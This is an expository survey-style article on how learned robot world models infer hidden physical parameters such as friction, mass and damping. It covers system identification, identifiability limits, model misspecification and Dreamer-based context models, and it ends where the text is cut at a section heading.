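# Learned world models that infer hidden physical parameters, and how they fare when the physics changes

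## Hidden physical parameters and what it means to change them

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment, usually given the actions an agent takes. Roboticists train such models on recorded or simulated motion and use them to plan. A program tries many candidate actions inside the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Much of what determines that result isn't visible in an image of the scene. An opaque bottle looks the same full or empty, yet it tips differently under the same push. Several families of world model infer such hidden quantities from observed motion, without being given their values. Whether their predictions still hold when those quantities change is a separate question, which is harder to test than it seems.

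Two pucks that look identical leave a hand at 1 m/s and slide until friction stops them. Friction pulls back on a puck of mass m with a force μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s². Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg whatever the puck weighs, so a puck with starting speed v travels a distance d = v²/(2μg). If one puck has μ = 0.1 and the other has μ = 0.2, the first slides 0.51 m and the second 0.26 m.

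A model trained on equal numbers of both pucks, and given only the first frame and the launch speed, minimises squared error by predicting the mean of the two outcomes, 0.38 m. Neither puck stops there, and the prediction is about 13 cm off for each. More training data of the same kind will not fix this, because nothing in the input shows which puck was launched.

### State, parameter and transition

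The puck's position and velocity make up its state, which changes from moment to moment. Its friction coefficient is a physical parameter, a quantity that stays fixed within one scene and governs the motion. The parameter is hidden if the model does not receive it. Writing s for the state, a for the action and θ for all the parameters together, the next state is

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, θ).

Here, a parameter differs from a state only in that its symbol, θ, has no time index. For the sliding puck, the function f reduces the speed by μgΔt and advances the position by the speed times Δt over each short time step Δt, until the speed reaches zero. Doubling the friction changes only the value of μ, whereas replacing dry friction with air drag, which grows with speed, would change f itself.

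Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, also uses θ. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls it the context. It defines the context as something that can differ between episodes but stays fixed within each one, and that the agent may or may not observe. The survey builds on the hidden-parameter Markov decision process of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2016), in which an unseen number controls how the environment moves from one state to the next.

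A model that works from video does not receive positions and velocities as input. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) sorts world models by whether they predict the next observation, such as an image, or the next state. That state can consist of explicit physical variables, such as object poses and velocities, or it can be latent, a learned vector that summarises what the model has observed. A latent state may mix θ with s, so some architectures reserve a separate context vector for the physics of the scene. Latent dynamics models, neural ODEs (networks that learn the state's rate of change) and graph networks (which treat objects as nodes and their interactions as links) store this information in different places.

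To see more than one step ahead, a model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. The resulting long forecast, called a rollout, is where a wrong parameter harms accuracy. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot arm striking a puck across a table and trained DINO-WM, a latent world model built on a pretrained image encoder, without any information about the puck's physics. Predictions were scored by the overlap between the puck's predicted and true outlines, where 100 is perfect. The model scored 93.4 when predicting one frame ahead from real frames, but 58.6 in a rollout from the opening frame. When it also received the true mass, friction and air drag, its rollouts scored 75.8, so roughly half of the drop comes from the hidden physics and the rest from ordinary accumulation of error.

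### Changing a parameter in a simulator

Changing θ in the laboratory means making another puck, while in a simulator it means editing a number. A physics engine such as MuJoCo, which computes the motion of jointed bodies in contact, takes masses, friction coefficients, joint damping and gravity as settings. An altered-physics simulator runs the same scene in the same engine with one or more of these settings moved away from their training values. For a two-link arm, Luo and colleagues drew the damping of each joint from between 0.005 and 0.020 N·m·s/rad. For the puck, they varied mass, table friction and the density of the surrounding air. Researchers like simulators because they know the true parameter values and can hold appearance fixed, so that a model cannot guess that a puck is heavy because it looks like metal. They can also rerun an episode with only one parameter changed. Tan, Xu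 and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* with PokeWorld, a simulator they built in which a robot finger pushes identical-looking objects. They ran matched episodes with the same start and the same actions, where only the mass, the drag or the contact stiffness differs.

Keeping the parameter hidden takes some care. After each strike, Luo and colleagues moved the robot arm to a fixed position so that its pose could not reveal information. They also kept the friction range narrow, from 0.0305 to 0.0435, because on a much rougher table most pucks would stop almost at once and the scenes would hardly differ. By the sliding formula alone, the longest slide in that range is 1.43 times the shortest, compared with a factor of two for the pucks above. How much a model loses by ignoring a parameter depends a good deal on choices such as this range.

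Some parameter changes don't affect certain motions. In *FoLaSim*, a simulator that runs on the unmodified MuJoCo engine, Gu and Yan (2026) construct "form twins", mechanisms that look identical but obey different laws. One method multiplies the density of every moving part by a factor c and scales the damping and friction to match. The twins behave identically when they move freely, but under the same motor torque the denser one accelerates only 1/c times as much. Similarly, the sliding puck's stopping distance doesn't depend on its mass, so only a push of known force would reveal the mass. A model can therefore pass a changed-mass test without learning anything about mass if the test includes only free sliding.

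### What a model can do about a parameter it cannot see

Luo and colleagues describe uncalibrated predictions as collapsing toward the average over the training scenes, which is the 0.38 m forecast again. When they extended the model's memory from 3 frames to 15, the share of planning tasks it solved with their puck fell from 26.7% to 24.0%. The longer memory probably did not help because a rollout begins at the first frame, so the extra memory fills up with the model's own predictions, which contain no evidence about this particular puck.

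Models that generate video by sampling produce one sharp future at a time instead of a blurred mean, but their samples can imply different physics. *OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) describes how two predicted pushes of the same cube may each look plausible, although one requires a high-friction table and the other a low-friction one.

An agent choosing actions can reasonably ignore the parameter, since a firm enough grip holds both the heavy bottle and the light one. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) treats this kind of robustness as one of the two main approaches to changed environments. It does not carry over to forecasting, because no single predicted stopping point is right for both pucks.

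Researchers can also give a model the true parameter values as input, both in training and in the test scene. These privileged parameters are rarely available in practice, because someone would have to know which quantities matter and measure them, so they mostly serve as a reference for comparison. In the puck task, where the arm gets one strike and the puck must stop within 3 cm of the target, the model with the true values succeeded on 66.7% of 75 tasks.

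Inference from calibration data needs no such measurements, because the model infers what it can about the physics from a short record of motion in the test scene. Luo and colleagues used 12 frames from a different episode with the same puck. An encoder compresses these frames into a context vector of 64 numbers, which the predictor reads at every step, while the network's weights stay fixed. This version solved 42 of 75 tasks (56.0%), compared with 50 for the model given the true values and 20 without calibration. The gap between 42 and 50 could be due to chance in a sample of this size, but the model clearly solved more tasks with calibration than without it. System identification also infers the physics from recorded motion, but does so by fitting the unknown numbers in an explicit physical model.

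The remaining option is to update the weights by training further on data from the new scene. Luo and colleagues say that developers typically adapt existing world models to each deployment this way, and they object to how much computation it takes. Each change of puck would also require more training, whereas inferring a new context vector takes only another short clip.

### Three tests under one name

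Researchers use the word "generalisation" for experiments that differ in what the model receives about the new physics. (The word has an older use too. Kirk and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning it historically meant coping with new states in one unchanged environment, such as the familiar puck thrown at 2 m/s.)

Some experiments give the model the new value of θ, so they test only whether it has learned how motion depends on θ. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, trained a model on particles with charges of magnitude 1 and then set the charge to three magnitudes absent from training. They had supplied the rule for how charge enters the dynamics, and the predictions transferred to the new values. Where no such rule was available, they wanted the model to make no prediction, because learned simulators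 often keep applying the training law after a parameter changes.

In other experiments, the model must infer the value from calibration data. Failures are then harder to interpret, because the model may have misjudged the friction, or judged it correctly and mispredicted the slide. Successes also need checking, since a model could do respectably while ignoring the calibration clip. A simple check is to swap in the clip of a different object. In *IMPLY*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) gave a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC the calibration data of the wrong object, and the correlation between its forecasts and the object's real physics fell to 0.05, so the model had been relying on the clip.

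Other experiments give the model neither the value nor any calibration data. *DreamSAC* (2026) does this in its gravity, friction and heavy-block tests. The model trains at one standard setting and is then tested with gravity 1.5 times as strong, friction twice as strong, or a 10 kg block in place of a 2 kg one. The equivalent for a model trained only on the 0.1 puck is to be tested on the 0.2 puck with no indication that the friction has changed. Its first forecast will be 0.51 m, double the true distance, and no understanding of physics could have corrected it, because the opening frame is the same for both pucks.

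Such a test can measure how well an agent copes after the physics changes. An agent with memory may infer the hidden parameters from evidence it gathers during the episode, which the definitions of Kirk and colleagues permit. An agent can also succeed with a poor model by replanning after it observes the results of its actions. With the uncalibrated model of Luo and colleagues, the two-link arm reached its goal in 52.0% of tasks with a single plan and in 82.7% when it could replan twice. A good task score under changed physics is therefore weak evidence that the model's forecasts were good.

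### Inside the training range, outside it, and new combinations

Whether the new value falls inside the training range matters as much as whether the model receives it. If training covered friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.2, then predicting at 0.15 is interpolation and predicting at 0.3 is extrapolation. Packer and colleagues used this distinction in an early protocol for evaluating reinforcement learning agents. Each of their six control environments came in three versions, with parameters fixed at the defaults, drawn at random from a range around the defaults, or drawn from more extreme values outside that range. Agents did worse at extrapolation than at interpolation. Ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments interpolated fairly well, and they did better than methods designed for generalisation.

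With two or more parameters, a test can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Suppose every light puck in training was slippery and every heavy puck was rough. A light, rough puck would then have a familiar mass and a familiar friction, but the pairing would be new. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, and define it as a point outside the training set but inside its convex hull, the region enclosed by a surface stretched tightly around all the training points. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) likewise tests video models separately on familiar conditions, conditions outside the training distribution, and new combinations.

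New combinations of parameters can be a fairly easy test. One version of PokeWorld in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) has 2,800 combinations of mass, drag and stiffness. For each pairing of mass and drag, 20 of the 28 stiffness settings are used for training, 4 for validation and 4 for the final test. Each test combination is therefore new, but the training set includes 20 others with the same mass and drag. Success on new combinations also does not guarantee extrapolation. Wang and colleagues compared two models that both correctly predicted an unseen mixture of charges, but only the one with the charge dependence built in as a separate factor extrapolated the law.

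In results tables, "unseen" often means that a configuration is new but its parameters fall within the training range, so the test measures interpolation. The 15 test configurations of Luo and colleagues, for example, come from the same ranges as the 135 training ones. To test extrapolation, they set the damping of one arm joint above and below its training range. The model that received the true damping value then performed much worse, because it had not learned the effects of values that size, while the model that inferred a context vector from a clip held up better.

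How far a parameter moves beyond the training range also matters. Another *DreamSAC* protocol trains walking robots on the lower 80% of a range of masses, damping and friction, and the paper interprets success on the rest as evidence that the model learned the functional form of the dynamics. It may have, but a smooth curve fitted to the lower 80% will often stay accurate some distance past that range, whatever its form. Larger changes to a single parameter can cause larger errors. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), the error in a model's predicted acceleration for a damped pendulum rose from 0.41 rad/s² at the training parameters to 2.74 rad/s² with a longer rod and no refitting.

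## Explicit system identification, and what the data can reveal

When a pendulum's rod changes length, an engineer who has the pendulum's equation can re-estimate that length and predict correctly again. System identification has this advantage because the function f comes from known physics, so a short recording is often enough to estimate the parameters θ. A learned world model has to get both f and θ from data, which makes system identification the natural standard of comparison. System identification also has a theory of which parameters a recording can determine, and that theory applies equally to learned models.

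### Fitting a known equation to recorded motion

The engineer first chooses the equations and which of their parameters to treat as unknown. The engineer then drives the system with known inputs, such as motor commands, and records how it moves. An optimiser searches for the parameter values that make simulated motion match the recording. Finally, the engineer tests the fitted simulator on motion left out of the fit.

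Matching usually means least squares. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, write the estimate as

θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ_t ‖f(s_t, a_t, θ) − s_{t+1}‖²

with a further sum over all recorded trajectories. Each term takes a recorded state and action, simulates one step with candidate parameters θ, and squares the distance to the state that actually followed. The estimate θ̂ is the candidate with the smallest total.

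One step is often too short for a wrong parameter to stand out from sensor noise, so many methods simulate a short segment before comparing it with the recording. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) did this for a geared robot motor with a built-in controller in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*. They sent the motor position commands, recorded the joint's angle and velocity, and fitted the controller's stiffness, its damping, and the rotor's inertia as it acts at the joint. On a held-out recording, the simulated angle was off by 8.73 milliradians (half a degree) on average, compared with 14.20 for a network trained on torque measurements from a test stand.

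They also repeated the fit from 25 random starting points, and the stiffness came out at 3.684 N·m/rad with a spread of only 0.013. The optimiser therefore reliably finds the same minimum, but the stiffness could still be wrong, because every run fitted the same equations to the same data.

### Linear regression for robots, gradients for harder cases

For robot arms, a rearrangement makes the fit much easier. Instead of predicting motion from torque, the engineer calculates what torque the recorded motion must have required. Take a pendulum with a mass m at the end of a light rod of length l, with joint damping b and angle q from the vertical. The torque at the joint is

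τ = ml²·q̈ + b·q̇ + mgl·sin q

where q̇ and q̈ are the angular velocity and acceleration. Once the motion is on record, q̈, q̇ and sin q are known at every instant. The torque is then a weighted sum of known quantities, and the unknown weights are ml², b and mgl. Ordinary linear regression finds them without simulating anything.

The same holds for an arm with many joints. The kinetic and gravitational energy of each small piece of a link is proportional to the piece's mass. If the link is rigid, its total energy depends on how its mass is distributed only through ten numbers: the total mass, three products of mass and centre-of-mass position, and six moments and products of inertia. The energy is linear in these numbers. Differentiating the energy gives the joint torques, so the torques are also linear in the ten numbers, for any motion.

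*Coordinate-Independent Robot Model Identification* (2026) explains that identification becomes a convex problem when the equations of motion are linear in the unknown parameters, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. However, the engineer needs torque measurements and accelerations, and calculating accelerations from recorded positions amplifies the noise. *RigPI* (2026) adds that the linear assumption often fails when objects make contact or when the motion has to be estimated from video.

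In those cases, the engineer goes back to simulating forwards, where the motion depends nonlinearly on the parameters. One option is a black-box search, which runs the simulator with many candidate settings and concentrates on the better ones. Another is a differentiable simulator, which also calculates how the error would change with each parameter, so the optimiser can adjust all of them at once. When Kovalev and colleagues fitted only three unknowns, both methods reached an error of 8.73 milliradians in about a minute and a half. They then replaced the motor formula with a neural network of about 1,200 weights, a size at which they consider black-box search impractical. They used gradients to fit the network in two minutes, and the error fell to 7.54 milliradians.

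Gradients also have a drawback, since they rely on smoothed approximations of contact. For this reason, Shin and colleagues prefer black-box search, which they used to fit up to 68 parameters of a simulated humanoid. The case for gradients is therefore strongest when there are very many unknowns, such as when a neural network must estimate the motion from images.

### What one slide determines

Suppose the puck launched at 1 m/s slides 0.51 m. Rearranging d = v²/(2μg) gives μg = 1/(2 × 0.51) = 0.98 m/s². The slide determines only this product. A friction coefficient of 0.1 under Earth's gravity fits the measurement, and so does 0.2 under half that gravity. More slides on the same table can't separate μ from g, because doubling either one has the same effect at every launch speed.

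Identifiability is the question of whether the available observations could determine a parameter at all. Here μg is identifiable, while μ and g separately are not. Whether that matters depends on what the engineer wants to predict:

| Explanation of the 0.51 m slide | Next push, at 2 m/s | Push at 1 m/s after gravity changes to 1.62 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.1, g = 9.8 m/s² | 2.04 m | 3.09 m |
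| μ = 0.2, g = 4.9 m/s² | 2.04 m | 1.54 m |

The product is enough to predict the next push on the same table, but under lunar gravity the two explanations give predictions that differ by a factor of two. An engineer who knows the equation and that the first slide took place on Earth can rescale the deceleration to 0.98 × 1.62/9.8 = 0.162 m/s² and predict a slide of about 3.1 m. A model that has stored only the value 0.98, with no rule for how gravity affects it, cannot do this. It could still learn the new value, 0.162, from one push under lunar gravity.

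Ambiguities like this are common in robots. If an arm's first joint turns about a vertical axis, the first link's moment of inertia about that axis affects the torques, but its mass does not. *A Geometric Method for Base Parameter Analysis in Robot Inertia Identification* (2025) describes how joint constraints usually make some inertial parameters impossible to identify independently. For one surgical robot arm, *Dynamic Model Identification and Gravity Compensation for the dVRK-Si Patient Side Manipulator* (2026) counts 48 identifiable combinations and 126 dependent parameters, whose effects duplicate those of the others. The missing values are harmless as long as the arm's mounting doesn't change, but if someone bolts the base to a wall, the first link's mass starts to affect the torques.

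### Why the choice of motion matters

The overall scale of mass can't be determined from free motion, as with the form twins described earlier. Without a motor, a pendulum's acceleration depends on its physical parameters only through g/l and b/(ml²), so a 1 kg bob with damping of 0.1 N·m·s/rad swings exactly like a 10 kg bob with damping of 1 N·m·s/rad on a rod of the same length.

Statisticians quantify such limits with Fisher information, which adds up the squared sensitivity of each measurement to a parameter and divides by the noise variance. Its inverse sets a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. Gu and Yan prove that the information about the common scale of inertia, gravity forces and damping is zero in free motion.

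Other parameters are identifiable in principle, but only from motion that depends on them. For example, a motor pushes a cart of mass m with a known force F against a drag cv. At the start, the speed is near zero and the acceleration F/m gives the mass. At a steady speed, the acceleration is zero and F/v gives the drag coefficient c. A recording of only the steady part contains no information about the mass.

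Shin and colleagues worked out what happens in between, when motion excites both parameters but in similar ways. In their example, θ is the response to an input u and φ is the damping. If the estimate of φ is wrong, the error in θ̂ averages

(φ̂ − φ) · Σ u_t ẋ_t / Σ u_t²

so one error compensates for the other. Under a sustained push, the input and the velocity have the same sign throughout and the ratio is large. Pushing twice as hard doubles both and leaves the ratio where it was. Alternating strong and weak pushes brings it close to zero. In simulation, both kinds of motion led to fits close to the noise floor, but the sustained push left large errors in the parameters and much larger errors on held-out motion. A good fit to the recording is therefore weak evidence of correct parameters, which is why the held-out test needs to contain different kinds of motion.

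They then searched automatically for commands under which each parameter has an effect that changes in the others cannot reproduce. For a simulated four-legged robot with 50 unknown parameters, this gave an average error of 7.3% of the search range, compared with 10.3% for the best previous method. For a small quadrotor, an older criterion did better. Identifying the parameters from ordinary walking gave most of the practical benefit. Walking controllers trained with the simulator's default parameters fell in 22% of trials, compared with 2.6% after identification from ordinary walking and 0.7% after identification from the designed motion.

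Contact also limits what can be inferred from motion. In simulated tasks, Gu and Yan recovered the inertia of all 12 leg links of a trotting robot to within 0.05 of the true scaling factors, but only 3 of 6 links of an arm picking up an apple. Because of the supporting contacts, shifting mass between the arm's wrist and gripper made no visible difference.

A tight controller also removes information about the load from the motion. Suppose a motor pulls a joint toward its commanded angle with a torque proportional to the remaining error. With a gain of 10 N·m/rad, a load that needs 1 N·m leaves the joint 0.1 rad short, and a load that needs 2 N·m leaves it 0.2 rad short. With a gain of 100 N·m/rad, the errors shrink to 0.01 and 0.02 rad. The difference between them is a tenth as large, so the information in the motion, which depends on the square of that difference, falls to a hundredth. The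 motor torques are still 1 and 2 N·m, so torque data would still distinguish the loads.

Gu and Yan prove this for smooth motion and motors that do not reach their torque limits. In the limit of high controller gain γ, the Fisher information in the motion falls as 1/γ², while the information in the motor effort approaches a constant. They also tested this on a real arm. A 47 g wrench in the gripper changed the joint angles by 0.33°, only three times the change from a 6 g block used to measure repeatability. The wrench changed the shoulder motor's load by 1.95% of its rated torque, about ten times the block's effect.

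It is therefore hard to infer the mass a well-controlled arm is carrying from position data alone. Not knowing the mass hardly matters for forecasting the arm's motion under the same controller. The error of Gu and Yan's learned model, which received only positions and commands, rose by 0.02° with the wrench. It would matter for predicting torque, or motion under a weaker controller, much as knowing μg is no longer enough when gravity changes.

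### The same limits for learned world models

A world model has the added difficulty of finding the state as well as the dynamics. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study when a model can recover both from observations that distort the state in an unknown, nonlinear way. They assume that the true state z follows z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t plus Gaussian noise, and that the model learns by predicting its own next latent state. They prove that two conditions together are sufficient to recover the state and dynamics.

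The first concerns the state. Every direction of the true state must be more predictable than any nonlinear function of the state, or the model may learn a warped version. The condition is λ_min > λ_max², where λ_min and λ_max are the variances of the least and most predictable directions. For example, it holds for values of 0.5 and 0.6 but fails for 0.5 and 0.9. In experiments, the errors changed smoothly across the boundary, so failing the condition does not mean that learning breaks down. Even when the condition holds, the model recovers the state only up to a rotation, so no single latent number has to correspond to position or speed.

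The second condition is that actions must vary even when the state is the same. Suppose the true dynamics are z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t + a_t, and whoever collected the data always chose a_t = −0.2z_t. Then every recorded transition satisfies z_{t+1} = 0.3z_t. Only the combined behaviour of system and controller can be identified from these data, so a model in which actions do nothing fits them perfectly, but its forecast is wrong as soon as a planner chooses a different action.

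Random variation in the actions restores identifiability, but only weakly when the variation is small. Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose error on new actions is 1/σ² times its error on the training data, where σ is the standard deviation of the random part of the actions, relative to actions of unit variance. With σ = 0.1, that is a factor of 100. They built this model as a worst case, so ordinary training need not produce errors that large. Their trained models did show the same trend, and planning errors nearly vanished once the actions varied enough.

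Demonstrations by skilled operators and data from trained controllers often have little such variation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) found a related effect in recovering state. A model could recover the state of a simulated two-link arm when the data covered the arm's configurations evenly, but not when the data came from a goal-directed controller.

Neither condition is enough to recover hidden friction, because the theorem requires each observation to contain the full state, and an image of a puck does not contain the friction coefficient μ. To infer a hidden parameter, the model also needs a history in which that parameter has had a visible effect. Even with such a history, a model may fail to use the information in it. Tan and colleagues built PokeWorld to test for this failure.

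### Identification from images

System identification normally starts from measured positions. *Physics-as-Inverse-Graphics* (Jaques, Burke and Hospedales, 2020) showed that a network could learn both positions and parameters from unlabelled video if given the equations. An encoder estimates each object's coordinates in the first few frames, and a second network estimates velocities from them. A differentiable physics engine then predicts later positions using the known equations with unknown constants. A decoder draws the predicted frames, and training adjusts the constants and all the networks together to reduce the difference from the real frames.

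Jaques and colleagues' system succeeded because its decoder pastes a learned picture of each object at exactly the coordinates it receives. With an ordinary neural decoder, a latent coordinate could correspond to any place in the image, and the equations of motion would then apply to meaningless numbers. An earlier system by Belbute-Peres and colleagues (2018), which lacked this constraint, learned nothing unless some frames had position labels.

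For two balls joined by a spring, the method estimated a stiffness of 4.26 and a rest length of 6.17, where the true values were 4.0 and 6.0. For three balls attracting one another, it estimated a gravitational constant of 65.7, where the true value was 60. All the estimates were within 10% of the true values. In the gravity scenes, Jaques and colleagues had to fix either the mass or the gravitational constant to learn the other. This is the same ambiguity as with the puck, because when the balls have equal mass, their accelerations depend only on the product of the mass and the constant.

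Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, applied the idea to systems under control, including a cart balancing a pole and a simulated lunar lander. Their model uses equations with 4 to 10 unknown parameters. Training requires some information about the state, but this can be as rough as a range of possible positions, like the output of a noisy sensor. For the cart and the lander, the learned parameters came close to the simulators' true values. They also tested a small racing car, using an approximate equation and with no true values to compare with. Their evidence for recovering true parameters therefore comes only from the two systems whose equations they knew.

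Both methods show that the motion in video can be enough to identify physical constants. But they learn one set of constants for a whole training set, so a puck with different friction would require a new fit.

### When the equations are wrong

All of this assumes that the chosen equations can describe the real system. If they cannot, the model is misspecified, but the optimiser still returns the best-fitting parameter values.

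Suppose the puck is slowed by drag proportional to its speed instead of dry friction. Its deceleration is then kv, and a puck launched at speed v travels a distance v/k. With k = 1.96 per second, a launch at 1 m/s again produces a slide of 0.51 m. An engineer who assumes dry friction obtains μg = 0.98 m/s², which fits that slide perfectly. At 2 m/s, the fitted equation predicts 2.04 m, but the puck stops at 1.02 m. Fitting both pushes together nearly doubles the estimate to μg = 1.85 m/s², although the table hasn't changed, and gives predictions of 0.27 m and 1.08 m.

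Collecting more data does not remove this kind of error. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a simulator's output is always too high by a fixed amount λ. As the number of observations grows, the estimate settles exactly λ below the true value, and the engineer becomes more certain of that wrong estimate.

The error can also distort parameters that seem unrelated to it. *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) studies a spring that stiffens only in part of its range. A fit that leaves this out can get both the stiffness and the damping wrong. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026) describes a case from astronomy in which an approximation of how light is emitted distorted estimates of a black hole's mass. Adjusting the mass of the nearby stars in the models compensated for the approximation and improved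 the fit. But the observed motion fixes only the combined mass of the stars and black hole, so the black hole's estimated mass shifted to keep the total the same and became less accurate.

A standard remedy is to add a term for the discrepancy between simulator and reality and estimate it alongside the parameters. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends this when the remaining errors vary smoothly with the experimental conditions, or when predictions get worse under new conditions. The puck would show both signs, with predictions too short at low speed and too long at high speed. But a discrepancy term that can take any shape can also account for the friction itself, leaving μg undetermined, so *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* restricts the discrepancy to a limited region and a few candidate formulas.

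The motor study suggests how large the problem is on real hardware. When Kovalev and colleagues let the optimiser choose a separate torque at every time step instead of using the three-parameter motor formula, the error fell from 8.73 to 2.86 milliradians. Some of that gain may come from fitting noise, but the formula itself probably caused much of the 8.73 milliradian error. They also identified the joint parameters of another robot, which they described as effective values for the simulator, not measurements of the hardware. Even so, a walking controller trained with those values travelled 1.64 m in a fixed time, compared with 1.12 m for one trained with the defaults.

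Simulated experiments mostly leave this weakness out, because they generate and fit the data with the same kind of equations. Gu and Yan corrupted the inertia and friction values of simulated robots, then recovered them from one episode of motion and motor effort. For six arms and a robot hand, the error in predicted forces on held-out motion fell from between 1.5% and 46% to below 0.1%. On a real humanoid, the best fit by Shin and colleagues reduced the prediction error on held-out motion by 14.4%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason for caution about tests in altered-physics simulators. If the fitted model is the same engine that produced the data, it is never misspecified, so such a test shows the best case for system identification.

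## Latent dynamics models that infer physics from interaction

A latent dynamics model has to represent anything it learns about mass or friction in its latent state because, unlike in system identification, there is no equation with constants to fit. Much of the work on this problem builds on Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that trains inside its own world model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran the third generation of Dreamer with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from simulated walking to collecting diamonds in Minecraft.

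### Where a hidden parameter can go in Dreamer

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into two parts. The recurrent state h_t is a running memory, and z_t is a random sample that describes what is in the current input x_t, such as a camera image. Three networks connect them:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})  (sequence model)

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)  (encoder)

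ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)  (dynamics predictor)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". Other networks reconstruct the input from h_t and z_t, and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

While the agent acts in the real environment, the encoder reads each new image. An imagined rollout has no new images, so the dynamics predictor draws ẑ_t from the memory h alone, and the sequence model uses that draw to compute the next h. Dreamer's actor network, which chooses actions, learns from imagined rollouts of 16 steps. To make these rollouts realistic, training penalises the gap between the dynamics predictor's distribution p and the encoder's distribution q, which is large whenever an image shows something that the memory did not predict.

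These equations have no input for the physical parameters θ. Since a single image does not reveal friction, information about it can enter only through h_t, which accumulates evidence from earlier images and actions. One image gives the puck's position, two give its speed, and three give its deceleration. h_t has to hold all three, and keep the deceleration fixed through a rollout while it updates the other two. h_t is reset at the start of each episode, so the model loses whatever the last slide revealed about the puck.

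Training only weakly rewards the model for storing the deceleration. The two pucks with friction 0.1 and 0.2, both launched at 1 m/s, are less than a millimetre apart after 0.04 s, although they stop 25 cm apart. Hafner and colleagues also switch off the penalty on the gap between p and q once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training concentrates on other errors. A parameter with a small effect on each step may fall below that threshold and still cause large errors in a long rollout.

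Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* that the memory has a fixed size, so evidence about gravity has to share space with object motion and sensor noise. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents Dreamer's fourth generation, which has a new objective and architecture. The studies of hidden physics described below modify the recurrent versions or use other latent models.

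### Keeping the parameter apart from the state

An obvious remedy is to give the physics its own vector. The hidden-parameter Markov decision process already separates the physics formally, and lets the hidden parameters affect the reward as well as the motion. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017) applied this formalism to transfer learning, where experience with some instances should speed up learning on new ones.

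*Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits the learned model into two parts. One infers a context vector, and the other predicts the next state from the current state, the action and that vector. Training requires the vector to help with prediction both forwards and backwards in time. Friction, for example, affects both predictions, since a sliding puck was faster a moment ago and will be slower a moment later. The learned vector also improved agents that choose actions without a world model.

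In later designs, the vector can be the true value of the parameter, an estimate of it from the last few steps, or a summary of a separate calibration clip.

### Supplying the true value

Supplying the true value removes the inference problem and leaves the question of whether a separate input helps at all. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, changed Dreamer's sequence model to

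h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, θ)

and also gave θ to the decoder, the reward predictor, and the networks that choose and evaluate actions. The memory no longer has to store θ, because the model receives it again at every step of a rollout.

They compared this with two simpler options: ordinary Dreamer trained on varied physics with θ hidden, and a version that appended θ to the observation. In the second, only the encoder receives θ, and the encoder does not run during a rollout, so the latent state still has to store the value.

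The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Walker, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk. Agents trained on 100 parameter values from a range, and tests included values above and below it. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches an expert trained specifically for the test physics. The table gives the scores outside the training range for agents that worked from images.

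| Task and parameter | Training range | Most extreme test values | θ hidden | θ appended to observation | θ as separate input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity (m/s²) | 4.9–14.7 | 0.98 and 19.6 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CartPole, pole length | 0.35–0.75 | 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| Walker, gravity (m/s²) | 4.9–14.7 | 0.98 and 19.6 | 0.708 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| Walker, motor strength | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1 and 2.0 | 0.571 | 0.635 | 0.623 |

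Inside the training range, all of these agents scored at least 0.94. The CartPole gravity test was too easy to be informative, since an agent trained only at normal gravity scored 0.938. Pole length separated the methods most clearly. The agents failed on most lengths outside the range, but not because they lacked information, since they could see the length in the image and, in two cases, also received it as a number.

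On Walker, the separate input was no better than appending θ to the observation. When the agents received sensor readings instead of images and both Walker parameters varied, the separate input did worse outside the training range (0.677) than ordinary Dreamer without θ (0.764). Giving an agent the true parameter values can evidently hurt its performance when those values are unlike any in training.

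Because task scores are weak evidence of how well a model forecasts, Prasanna and colleagues also examined the images the models reconstructed. They encoded and decoded images of poles shorter and longer than any in training. The version with θ appended to the observation reconstructed the shortest or longest pole from its training data. The version with θ as a separate input produced a blurred pole that was closer to the right length. The length of its reconstructed pole also changed when they swapped in a different θ for the same image, which suggests that the latent state had not simply absorbed the length. Both tests used a few example images and a visible property, so they provide little evidence about friction or mass.

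### Inferring a context vector from recent steps

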